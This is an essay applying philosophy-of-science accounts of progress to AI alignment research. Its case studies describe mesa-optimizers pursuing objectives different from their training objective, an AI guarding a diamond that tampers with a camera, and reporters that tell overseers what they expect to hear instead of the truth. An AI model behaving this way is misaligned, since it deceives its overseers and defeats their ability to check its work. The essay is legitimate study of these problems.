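# Philosophical accounts of scientific progress applied to AI alignment research

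## What does it mean for alignment research to make progress?

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers or users intend. The difficulty of doing this, called the alignment problem, arises because developers train modern AI systems by rewarding some outputs over others instead of writing goals into them line by line. A trained system may have learned what its developers wanted, or only something that earned the same rewards. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about what counts as scientific progress. Their debate bears on alignment because a fair amount of alignment research restates the problem without aligning a system or reporting an experiment, and whether such work is progress depends on what progress is.

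Alignment research produces training methods, measurements, demonstrations, definitions and arguments. One training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a model's answers and developers use the comparisons to push the model towards the kind of answer people preferred. In one kind of measurement, researchers ask a chatbot a factual question, ask it again with the user's wrong guess attached, and count how often the answer changes to match the guess. A demonstration shows that a failure can happen. In a well-known one, OpenAI trained a program to earn points in a boat-racing game, and the program circled a lagoon hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. Definitions include the split between outer alignment (whether the training objective matches what people want) and inner alignment (whether the objective the trained system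 pursues matches the training objective). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarises an argument by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that any superintelligence produced by current methods will be uncontrollable and will lead to human extinction.

That paper traces AI safety research back to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and credits a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning their worries into a technical agenda. The agenda named five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (scoring well without doing the job), oversight of systems whose work people cannot easily check, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. A list like this makes the problem more exact without solving it. Researchers can make a problem more exact by splitting it, by removing an ambiguity, or by saying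 what a solution would have to satisfy. Here, "sharpening the problem statement" means any work that does this without supplying a solution.

Such work may matter more in alignment than elsewhere in AI. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that progress towards general intelligence currently favours operational rigour, whereas alignment relies more on conceptual and epistemic rigour. Developers can perhaps build a capable system without a theory of intelligence, by adding computing power and seeing what works, but it is less clear that they can align one without knowing what they mean by alignment.

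### Which changes are improvements

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (Ilkka Niiniluoto, 2002, since revised) distinguishes cognitive progress, the advance of scientific knowledge, from economic progress (more funding), professional progress (higher status for scientists), educational progress (more skill) and methodical progress (new methods and finer instruments). The philosophical debate is about cognitive progress, which Finnur Dellsén's *Understanding scientific progress* (2021) describes as improvement in theories, hypotheses or other representations of the world. An alignment institute that doubles its staff has improved, but this alone is not cognitive progress.

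Restating the alignment problem changes how researchers represent it, so it cannot be ruled out as progress immediately, as a grant can. Whether the change is an improvement is still an open question, and a normative one. Suppose a project's success would count as progress on one account but not on another. Dellsén points out that only the first account gives scientists some reason to pursue the project. He concludes that philosophers should test accounts of progress against considered judgments about which projects deserve pursuit, and should pay little attention to what people are inclined to call "progress" in conversation. Some philosophers doubt that the standards for progress have any firmer basis than such judgments. Darrell Rowbottom, in *Scientific progress* (2023), argues that science has no overarching aims and that the standards are ultimately subjective.

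Science can progress through theories that are partly false, so progress cannot simply be the discovery of truths. The history of the atom is an example. John Dalton, who proposed the first modern atomic theory at the start of the nineteenth century, held that atoms were the smallest constituents of matter and could not be divided. About a century later, J. J. Thomson concluded from experiments with cathode rays that atoms contain negatively charged electrons, which he pictured as evenly spread through a positively charged substrate. Ernest Rutherford shot alpha particles through gold foil and inferred that most of an atom's mass sits in a positive core. Niels Bohr then revised Rutherford's theory so that electrons could gain or lose energy only in fixed amounts, which explained why hydrogen emits radiation only at certain wavelengths.

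In *Scientific Progress*, a survey of the debate, Dellsén uses this sequence to argue against what he calls the naïve view, that progress means discovering truths. All four theories are, strictly speaking, false, so on this view it is hard to see how each step could have been progress. Yet going back from Bohr to Thomson would plainly be a mistake.

Philosophers have offered four main replacements for the naïve view.

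- On the truthlikeness account, which Karl Popper began and Niiniluoto developed, science progresses when its theories come closer to the truth, so one false theory can improve on another by being less far off.
- On the problem-solving account of Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan, science progresses when its theories solve more problems, or more important ones, as Bohr's did with hydrogen.
- On Alexander Bird's epistemic account, science progresses when scientific knowledge accumulates, and a false theory can contribute through the true propositions that follow from it.
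- On Dellsén's own noetic account, science progresses when it enables people to understand a phenomenon better.

Shan (2022), in *Introduction*, reports no consensus on which approach to scientific progress is best. In his own new functional account, which derives from the problem-solving account, science progresses when researchers propose more useful ways of defining and solving problems. The inclusion of defining problems matters for alignment.

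The sequence of atomic theories does little to distinguish between these accounts, because defenders of each can find progress in it. Each new theory replaces an old one and is better by nearly any standard. Splitting the alignment problem into an outer and an inner part is a harder test, because someone who does this may have no theory before or after the split.

### Constituting progress and promoting it

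Much of the disagreement about such cases depends on a distinction that Dellsén draws in *Understanding Scientific Progress*. A cognitive change constitutes progress when it is an improvement regardless of its later effects, and promotes progress when it is an improvement only to the extent that it brings about later improvements or makes them more likely. In a footnote, he offers a test that involves imagining that the change had no effects, or only effects that clearly are not progress. If the change would still be an improvement, it constitutes progress; otherwise, it promotes progress.

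The test is easy to apply to alignment research, but its answer is hard to agree on. Suppose everyone in the field had read the definitions of outer and inner alignment and found them clear, but the definitions had never led to an experiment, method or theory. Would alignment research still have been better off for having them?

Dellsén gives a similar example, in which a scientist forms a new concept that scientists later use to state a theory that improves on its predecessors. Forming the concept, he writes, "would arguably not itself constitute progress", although it would definitely promote it. This remark gives only weak support for denying that restating the alignment problem is progress in its own right, because Dellsén hedges it with "arguably", offers it as an illustration without arguing for it, and is not discussing alignment. A sharper problem statement may also contain more than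 a concept. It might include the claim that a system could fail at inner alignment even if its training objective were exactly right, which is a claim about AI systems that can be true or false.

Something that only promotes progress can matter more than something that constitutes it, because the distinction concerns how a thing is valuable, not how valuable it is. Dellsén's *Promoting Scientific Progress* uses the example of the randomised controlled trial. On the truthlikeness account, the method only promotes progress, while many of the theories that researchers have used it to establish constitute progress. Yet the method has surely done more for science than any one of those theories. Similarly, even if money is desirable only because it brings happiness, a gain in money can be worth more than a small gain in happiness.

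The same paper gives promotion a definition. Leading to later progress is not enough. A botched experiment may prompt scientists to fix it, rerun it and learn a great deal, but if they would have learned even more by getting it right the first time, the botch did not promote progress. One has to compare what follows an episode with what would have happened otherwise, and since nobody can say which future will follow, the comparison has to be between expectations. Let D₁, D₂ and so on be the possible future developments of a science, let ρ(Dᵢ) be the amount of progress in development Dᵢ, and let Ch be objective chance. An episode E promotes progress to the extent that

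Σ ρ(Dᵢ) · Ch(if E were to occur, Dᵢ would occur)

exceeds

Σ ρ(Dᵢ) · Ch(Dᵢ).

Suppose that solving a certain alignment problem would be worth 100 units of progress, and that stating the problem more precisely would raise the chance of anyone solving it from 2 per cent to 5 per cent. Expected progress would rise from 2 units to 5, so the more precise statement promotes 3 units of progress. (Dellsén leaves open whether to use the difference or a ratio.) A modest experimental result contributes less if it constitutes 1 unit of progress and leads to no further progress.

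No funder knows the objective chances, so for decisions Dellsén replaces them with the decision-maker's own rational degrees of belief. A funder can therefore be reasonable in backing a restatement that turns out to help nobody. Neither version supplies the function ρ, which has to come from an account of what constitutes progress. A funder who says only that the work promotes progress still has to decide what it is supposed to promote: knowledge, solved problems, understanding or something else.

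Some philosophers question the distinction between constituting progress and promoting it. In recent work, Bird treats whatever promotes the aim of science, which he takes to be knowledge, as constituting progress. Dellsén thinks this is only a difference of wording, because on both views the episode is valuable for the achievement it brings about. That seems right as far as the episode's value goes. *Scientific progress and the myth of the constitution promotion distinction* (2022) poses a sharper challenge, arguing that the way scientists appraise new techniques and methodologies makes the distinction problematic. Scientists' appraisals do not settle the matter, since they have good reason to prize a method that promotes a great deal of progress. But if the challenge succeeds, nearly every current account of scientific progress has a serious problem, and whether work constitutes progress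 or only promotes it is a bad question to ask about alignment research or any other field.

Progress also comes in degrees. Adopting Tycho Brahe's model of the heavens, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the earth, would have been an improvement on Ptolemy's, but a smaller one than adopting Kepler's sun-centred model. Dellsén thinks a good account of progress should explain such differences, at least between episodes that concern the same topic. Bird has declined to address degrees of progress because he considers them a much harder question than whether progress has occurred. An account of progress in alignment can hardly leave them out, because people are more likely to dispute whether a clearer definition is worth a year of somebody's work than whether it is worth anything.

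Progress is always on some topic, and a single episode can improve matters on one topic while setting them back on another. Dellsén therefore treats progress on a topic as basic and defines overall progress as a sum across topics. He prefers to weight each topic by its scientific significance, so if the evolution of human beings is a more significant topic than the evolution of sea urchins, progress on it adds more to the total. In alignment, whether a paper counts as progress can depend on the topic chosen. A paper that specifies exactly what conditions a solution would have to satisfy might be progress on how AI systems can fail but not on how to train one that doesn't. Two people who disagree about whether the paper is progress may simply have different topics in mind.

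### The question for alignment research

On which of these accounts does work that states the alignment problem more sharply, without solving any part of it, count as progress? Where it does count, does it constitute progress or only promote it? Hardly anyone has published an answer. *Learning Curves in Orbit*, Stuart and Winters's interview study of space scientists, reports finding nothing in the philosophy of science on AI and scientific progress, and the study itself concerns AI as a research tool rather than alignment. Most verdicts about alignment therefore have to come from applying the accounts to particular pieces of work.

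The answer matters to researchers choosing projects and to funders. If sharpening definitions constitutes progress, a year or a grant spent on it can succeed even if nobody uses the results. If it only promotes progress, that work is wasted unless someone else builds on it, and a funder should ask who will.

People who evaluate finished alignment research have few settled standards. Citation counts are inadequate because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they show only that a publication has moved a community in some direction, which may be the wrong one. In her essays on the philosophy of alignment research, Nora Ammann asks how to measure progress but does not set norms. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) tries to turn her ideas into rules, including preregistration and proportioning claims to evidence. Those rules suit experiments, but it is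 harder to say what a researcher would preregister before dividing a problem into two.

Alignment research is only now developing peer review. *An alignment journal features and policies*, which describes plans for a new journal, says that informal review in the field is extremely uneven and often lacks deep expert scrutiny for all but the most popular work. In a discussion of what such a journal should accept, the physicist who posts as jessriedel worried that if publishing philosophy made the journal seem even slightly soft, it could hurt the journal at the start. An editor who shares that worry will be tempted to reject papers that only clarify the alignment problem, and would need an account of progress to know whether rejecting them was a mistake.

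## Which alignment work states the problem more sharply without solving it?

A researcher can sharpen a problem by splitting it, disambiguating it, adding requirements for a solution, or making it measurable by replacing a loose notion with a quantity that an experiment can estimate. A single paper often does several of these things and also reports findings or proposes remedies, so someone who calls the paper progress may be praising something other than the sharpening.

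Three papers will serve as test cases for the accounts of progress. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* splits the alignment problem into parts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* defines what would count as solving one part. *The Hot Mess of AI* redefines a disputed notion and then measures it.

### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment researchers had traditionally asked how to write an objective that captures what people want. They also knew that a trained system could behave as if it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded, which Jan Leike and colleagues had named the reward-result gap. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described how such a gap could arise if training produced a system with an objective of its own.

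"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works inside, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. The optimizer was the person who considered various designs and chose that one.

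When developers train a neural network, they choose a score, and a learning algorithm such as gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters a little at a time to raise it. The learning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of the parameters. The network it produces usually isn't an optimizer. A network that sorts pictures, for example, may only apply many learned rules of thumb. On some tasks, however, the best-scoring parameters might make the network itself search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the plan whose result rates highest. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer, after a Greek word for "below". Developers choose the base objective, which is the score used in training, but they don't choose the mesa-objective, by which the network rates its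 plans and which is whatever objective happened to produce good scores.

Suppose developers train an agent on mazes, reward it for reaching a door, and happen to use only red doors. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things will earn the same rewards. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects, the first agent goes to the door and the second goes, just as competently, to the red objects. The second agent goes wrong even though the developers rewarded exactly what they wanted.

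Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate outer alignment, which concerns the choice of base objective, from inner alignment, which they define as closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The agent that heads for red objects is a failure of inner alignment but not of outer alignment.

They also write down why training can miss such a failure. Let θ be the network's parameters, π a policy (a way of acting), O_base and O_mesa the two objectives, and E an expected value. Then training selects

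θ* = arg max_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

The base optimizer picks the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects this choice only through the policy, so training cannot distinguish between two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour on the training data.

A mismatch can go unnoticed in several ways. In proxy alignment, the network pursues something that correlated with the base objective in training. A cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible will clean well until it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again. In suboptimality alignment, a defect in the network keeps its behaviour good. A robot whose objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence may clean well only while its world model wrongly treats swept-up dirt as destroyed. In approximate alignment, the network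 cannot represent the base objective exactly and learns the closest approximation it can.

The paper also makes conjectures about when training would produce a mesa-optimizer at all. Suppose an environment comes in N variants, each of which needs a different policy, and the base optimizer has P bits of optimisation power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x) bits. The base optimizer has to spread the rest over all N variants, so the power applied to each variant is

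(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 variants, the best choice is 5 bits of search, which raises the total only from 100 to 102.5. With 40 variants, the best choice is 20 bits, which raises the total from 25 to 35. More varied environments therefore favour networks that search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and admit that its assumptions are questionable.

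"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) leaves the inner alignment problem open. It contains no complete theory of what makes a mesa-objective diverge from the base objective, no method that reliably aligns the two, and no general and precise definition of an optimizer. Hubinger et al. argued from theory rather than producing a mesa-optimizer in an experiment, because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They did not know whether the problem would be easy to solve, or whether developers could avoid it by preventing mesa-optimizers from forming. Their definition of inner alignment also covers only systems that search. The broader definition covers any trained system that pursues an objective, but it is somewhat less precise.

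### Eliciting latent knowledge

Outer alignment is hard partly because people can only reward what looks good to them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system contains a predictor that takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose videos they are likely to rate highest. Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks perfect. Yet the predictor could hardly have predicted that video accurately without representing the tampering somewhere. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting such information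 out of the predictor.

Others had stated versions of this problem before. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on "ontology identification", the task of translating goals stated in human concepts into the terms of an AI system's own model of the world. Christiano and colleagues credit that work and describe their own main contribution as a more precise discussion of the problem, possible approaches to it, and why it seems hard.

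The obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train it only on scenes that people understand, because nobody can supply reliable answers for the others. They would have to hope that a reporter trained to answer honestly on the first kind of scene also does so on the second.

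To see how that hope could fail, suppose the predictor and the human overseers both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, with probabilities for each dependence. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, whereas the humans have a single variable for where the diamond is. A reporter might learn to work out the diamond's location from the predictor's variables and answer accordingly. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator. Another reporter, the human simulator, might instead learn to answer with whatever a person watching the predicted video would conclude. If a thief takes the diamond in full view of the camera, both reporters answer that it is gone. If the thief has tampered with the camera so well that nobody could notice, the direct translator still answers that the diamond is gone,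 but the human simulator answers that it is safe.

People can judge every training scene, so both reporters get perfect scores. If people mislabel some scenes, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues look for a way out by playing a game between a builder and a breaker:

1. The builder proposes a strategy for training the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a possible situation in which the strategy might fail.
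3. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that situation.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy might produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent or implausible. If the argument fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

In one round, the builder suggests that a person should operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the scene. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a human could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An onlooker may never think of that flaw, so a reporter that imitates the onlooker will get the scene wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that uses human concepts but reasons better than any onlooker and checks for all hundred flaws. It answers every training question correctly but misses an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

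The builder then suggests penalising complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain an entire human model of the world, while a direct translator needs only a sort of dictionary. The breaker replies that the dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor is large enough and its concepts differ enough from ours, the dictionary will be more complicated than the human model, and the penalty will favour the human simulator.

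A subtler proposal rewards reporters for relying on early stages of the predictor's calculations, before it has computed what the camera will show. The breaker imagines a robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond later. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is still undecided. A reporter rewarded for answering early can save computation by answering "safe" at that point.

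To win the game, the breaker has to show that the model understood the question, that its answer was unambiguously wrong, and that it "knew" the answer was wrong, most plausibly because it correctly predicted the effects of the event it denied. An appendix gives the requirements for a solution. Starting from any model and its ordinary training, the developers must be able to produce a version that also answers questions in natural language, using a similar amount of computation in training. This version must run about as fast as the original, do about as well at the original task, and never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another.

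The quotation marks around "know" are in the original, and the main gap in the specification is what the word means. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and do not expect a formal definition of the problem until someone has solved it. They rely on human judgment, and argue that this is good enough for now because the failures they describe are clear. That seems reasonable when a diamond has left the room. It would be less reasonable if overseers who believed that miasma causes flu asked a system with an accurate model of viruses whether there was miasma at a party. Christiano and colleagues set cases like this aside, so their statement of the problem is precise only about the clearest cases.

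It is also very demanding, since the breaker's situation only has to be possible. Christiano and colleagues want a strategy that works however the predictor reasons, because a method that works for today's systems might fail suddenly for stronger ones. Someone who thinks real networks are unlikely to resemble the breaker's examples could object that this replaces the practical problem with a harder one.

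None of the strategies in the report works in this worst case. The ones its authors found most promising had no clear counterexample, but they were too vague to test. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent. Later work has kept the format. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* adds new strategies and counterexamples, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the contrast between translator and simulator to introduce a training method.

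### Bias, variance and incoherence

A mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective is dangerous because it pursues that objective competently and consistently. In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned that consistency with his hot mess theory, which holds that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour tends to become less coherent and harder to describe by a single goal. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he expected risks resembling industrial accidents or misinformation more than a takeover by one misaligned system. His evidence was a survey in which some people ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence, and other people ranked them by coherence. He therefore measured coherence only by people's impressions.

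Three years later, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, borrowed a measure from statistics. Ask a model the same question many times. Its average answer may be off target, which is bias, and its individual answers may scatter around that average, which is variance. With suitable definitions,

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error-incoherence on a set of questions is its total variance divided by its total error. It ranges from 0, when all of the error is consistent, to 1, when all of it is inconsistent. In the usual statistical setting, the variance comes from training a model repeatedly. For this measure, the model stays fixed, and the variance comes from randomness in generating its answers and, on some tasks, from changing the worked examples in its prompt.

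Take a question with two options, A and B, where A is correct. Write the answer A as (1, 0) and the answer B as (0, 1), and let the error of an answer be its squared distance from the correct one. (This is the Brier score, one of three measures that Hägele and colleagues tried, with similar results.) Suppose a model answers A in nine runs out of ten and B in the tenth. The error is 0 in nine runs and (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2 in the other, so the average error is 0.2. The average answer is (0.9, 0.1), so bias² is (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.1)² = 0.02. The other 0.18 is variance, and error-incoherence is 0.18/0.2 = 0.9. Models that answer correctly less often compare as follows:

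| Correct runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

Error-incoherence means something quite different from incoherence in the everyday sense. A model that is always wrong counts as perfectly coherent. On a single two-option question, error-incoherence equals the share of correct runs, so it rises whenever the model improves without becoming perfect. It doesn't always rise with improvement across a whole set of questions, because a model may improve until nearly all its remaining errors fall on a few questions that it always gets wrong, and then its error-incoherence is low.

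Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, using multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety-related behaviour. They usually ran each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Models reason for longer on harder questions, and difficulty alone could have explained this result, so they also compared different runs on the same question. The runs with longer reasoning were more incoherent, although they were about equally accurate.

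Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of various sizes to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which they interpret to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily.

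They also averaged E answers to the same question, which cut the variance to 1/E of its former size and left the bias unchanged, so error-incoherence fell. Averaging partly remedies inconsistent answers, but a system acting in the world often cannot undo an action and try again.

From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are likely to be inconsistent and serve no stable goal. This prediction goes well beyond the evidence. They did the work in the summer of 2025, on models that newer ones have since surpassed, and they did not investigate why variance rises with longer reasoning. Their main tasks had definite right answers, because bias can only be measured against a target, and they thought these tasks involved no meaningful error in the objective itself. That leaves out many of the cases that worry people about outer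 alignment.

The definition has drawn objections too. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, imagines a model with a variance of 10⁻³ and a bias of 10⁻⁶. Almost all of its error is variance, but he sees no reason to conclude that it won't coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests. He adds that a rock would count as extremely coherent. He is right that the share of error that comes from variance does not show whether a system is pursuing a goal. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the empirical finding but argues that the single measure lumps together failures with different causes and fixes, and so calls for finer distinctions. The preprint of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "error-incoherence" where the conference abstract has "incoherence", a small difference that makes the technical meaning clearer.

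Hägele and colleagues suggest a further split of their own, dividing bias into two parts:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec.

Here bias_mesa is the average deviation of the model's behaviour from its training objective, and bias_spec is the deviation of that objective from the intended one. These roughly match the inner and outer gaps, and variance is a kind of failure that belongs to neither. The match is inexact because an inner alignment failure, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, requires a wrong objective inside the system, whereas a system with no internal objective can still deviate from its training objective on average.

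### Which of the papers only sharpens

One test of whether a paper purely sharpens a problem is whether its main contribution would survive without its experiments, remedies and predictions. *Risks from Learned Optimization* easily passes. It splits the alignment problem into outer and inner alignment, and it separates three things that "what a system optimises for" could mean: what training selected the system to do, what it searches for internally, and what its behaviour appears to aim at. The paper's conjecture about varied environments could be false without blurring the distinction between outer and inner alignment. But if no trained system ever turned out to search, the inner problem as the paper defines it would never arise.

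*Eliciting latent knowledge* is a nearly pure case of sharpening a problem without solving it. It mainly adds requirements that a solution must meet, both in the game and in the appendix. The breaker's reply about dictionaries, for example, implies that a training strategy has to favour the direct translator even when the predictor is vastly more complicated than the human model. The report also distinguishes two things that people might mean by a correct answer, one that is true and one that a human judge would accept. The classification is less clear because its authors were trying to solve the problem. They recommend a stopgap, which is to train many different reporters and treat an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. But they did not test it or claim that it works in the worst case, so for present purposes the report is a sharpened problem with some unproven proposals.

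*The Hot Mess of AI* both sharpens a problem and reports experimental results. Its definition makes a loose idea measurable by splitting error into two parts, and Hägele and colleagues could have published that definition without running any models. But the paper's main claims are about what happens when models reason for longer or grow larger, and those depend on the experiments. The paper could therefore count as progress because of its measurements, even under an account of progress in which sharpening a problem does not count.

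## Does a sharper problem statement add to knowledge?

Bird (2007), in *What is Scientific Progress?*, argued that scientific progress is the accumulation of scientific knowledge. He holds that someone knows a proposition only if it is true, they believe it, and the belief is justified. In science, the justification comes from observations, experiments, calculations or other arguments. These three conditions aren't always enough. Someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time has a true belief and a good reason for it, but most philosophers would deny that they know the time. Bird, like Timothy Williamson, thinks that knowledge has no full definition in simpler terms.

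Justification is the difficult condition for papers that sharpen a problem, because they often contain conjectures that may well be true but had little evidence behind them when they were published. How much these conjectures count as progress depends on whether Bird is right to require justification.

### True by luck

At the start of the twentieth century, the French physicist René Blondlot came to believe in a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. He relied on subjective observations of a kind arguably known to be highly unreliable in the circumstances. N-rays do not exist, but Bird thinks that even if they had, it would be wrong to credit Blondlot with scientific progress, because his belief would have been true only by luck. If that is right, an account of progress based only on truth is incomplete.

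Darrell Rowbottom replied in *N-rays and the semantic view of scientific progress* that justification may be only a means to progress. Scientists who insist on evidence end up with more truths than those who guess, but the progress would consist in the truths. In *What scientific progress is not* (2010), he went further and argued that an unjustified change in belief can be progressive and that false beliefs can promote progress.

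Niiniluoto separates real progress, which depends on how close a theory is to the truth, from estimated progress, which depends on how close the evidence suggests it is. On this account, Blondlot's lucky guess would have been real progress that nobody was entitled to claim. Niiniluoto also finds the example artificial, since a scientific community seldom takes a theory seriously without some justification. Bird's later version of the case avoids this objection by supposing that scientists derive a true theory from an accepted one that turns out to be false. Niiniluoto's distinction still applies, because a theory can be closer to the truth than the evidence suggests, or further from it. When Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift, his theory was much closer to the truth than the evidence of the time suggested.

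Dellsén explains the intuition away. He thinks our disapproval of how Blondlot reached his belief makes us reluctant to call the result progress. In *Scientific Progress Without Justification* he adds that requiring justification would make progress implausibly rare in fields where scientists know that most or all earlier theories were false, because that record gives them a reason to doubt the next theory, however good it is. Stegenga (2023), in *Justifying Scientific Progress*, instead bases progress on justification and does not require truth.

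Since so much turns on an intuition, it is worth asking how many people have it. In 2014, Moti Mizrahi and Wesley Buckwalter gave nearly 400 people in the United States one of eight short stories about scientists looking for particles that travel faster than light. In four stories, a computer program produces an equation that demonstrates the existence of such particles. In the other four, the program makes particles in a circuit board go faster than light. The particles are real in every story. The result comes either on a day of routine work or during a freak power surge, and afterwards the scientists either figure out how the program did it or fail to. These are the average ratings of how far the episode was scientific progress:

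| | Routine day, scientists figure it out | Power surge, scientists figure it out | Routine day, they don't | Power surge, they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | 5.51 | 5.77 | 4.83 | 4.69 |
| Circuit board | 6.05 | 6.00 | 4.42 | 4.58 |

Whether the scientists could explain the result made a large difference (F(1,389) = 67.34, p < 0.01), especially in the circuit-board stories. The power surge made no detectable difference (p = 0.699).

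This helps Bird less than it may seem. A power surge is an unreliable source of equations, so the surge stories involve much of the luck that was supposed to disqualify Blondlot, and participants did not mind it. Mizrahi and Buckwalter acknowledge that using their results to support the epistemic account may require giving up the view that a reliable method alone can justify a belief. Scientists who figure out how a program reached its result also understand more than scientists who don't, so the ratings may reflect understanding as much as justification.

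In *Conceptions of Scientific Progress in Scientific Practice*, Mizrahi examined what scientists write instead of relying on intuitions. He searched JSTOR publications in fifteen subjects, from zoology to statistics, for "truth", "knowledge" and "understanding" within ten words of "aim" or "goal". Among 1,331,986 publications in the biological sciences, "aim" appeared near "truth" in 149, near "knowledge" in 1,100 and near "understanding" in 1,470. Averaged over the fifteen subjects, the shares of publications were about 0.02, 0.11 and 0.13 per cent, and the results for "goal" were similar. "Truth" appeared significantly less often than either of the other two words, but the difference between "knowledge" and "understanding" was not statistically significant.

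Mizrahi takes this as some, but not conclusive, support for accounts based on knowledge or understanding over accounts based on truth. He concedes that scientists who write "knowledge" may mean only true belief. The wording in some of his own examples is also weak evidence. In one, economists describe their goal as "understanding whether" a type of school helps poor children, where "finding out whether" would have worked as well. Computer science was not among the fifteen subjects, so the study provides little evidence about how AI researchers describe their aims. Niiniluoto makes the more basic objection that what counts as an improvement is a normative question, which cannot be settled by how scientists talk.

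So the argument about justification is unsettled. This leaves only some verdicts on alignment research open, because many claims in clarifying papers were well justified when they appeared.

### Sorting the claims

Questions and definitions are neither true nor false, so nobody can know them in Bird's sense. "How can we get the predictor to tell us what it knows?" is a request for information and contains none. The definition of inner alignment is a decision about how to use a term. A reader can learn that Hubinger and colleagues use the term this way, but that is knowledge about their usage, not about AI systems. On Bird's account, a bare restatement of the alignment problem adds nothing to knowledge, even if it later helps somebody's inquiry.

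But nobody publishes only a restatement. Splitting a problem in two is useful only if one part can be solved without the other, so a useful split comes with the claim that this is possible. That claim is true or false, and someone can know it. Bird takes his examples from the natural sciences, so the following verdicts apply his conditions to the three test papers but are not his.

| Claim | Support when published | Knowledge on Bird's account? |
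|---|---|---|
| A network can score perfectly on the training objective while pursuing a different one | Argument and example | Yes |
| In a toy model, varied environments favour networks that search | Calculation | Yes, about the toy model |
| Training advanced systems will produce mesa-optimizers with the wrong objective | Theory, without an experiment | No |
| A particular way of training a reporter does not guarantee honest answers | Counterexample | Yes |
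| Reporters trained on real systems will tend to simulate a human | Speculation | No |
| In the models tested, longer reasoning went with a larger share of error from variance | Experiment | Yes |
| When advanced systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will tend to be inconsistent | Extrapolation | No |

The first claim is about what can happen, so it needs no experiment. Anyone who understands the example of the red doors is justified in believing it. The claim was also partly new, because researchers knew of the gap between reward and result but did not have this account of how it could arise.

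*Eliciting latent knowledge* contributes mostly negative knowledge. Each time the breaker wins a round of the game between builder and breaker, the result is a reason to believe that some training strategy does not always work. Negative results count as progress on truth-based accounts as well as on Bird's. In a passage Mizrahi quotes, Rowbottom includes "T2 is false" among the kinds of truth whose discovery is progress. The report's worst-case standard makes this knowledge easier to get, since a single coherent case is enough to show that a proposal falls short. It also makes the knowledge weaker, because a strategy that carries no guarantee could still work on every system anyone ever builds.

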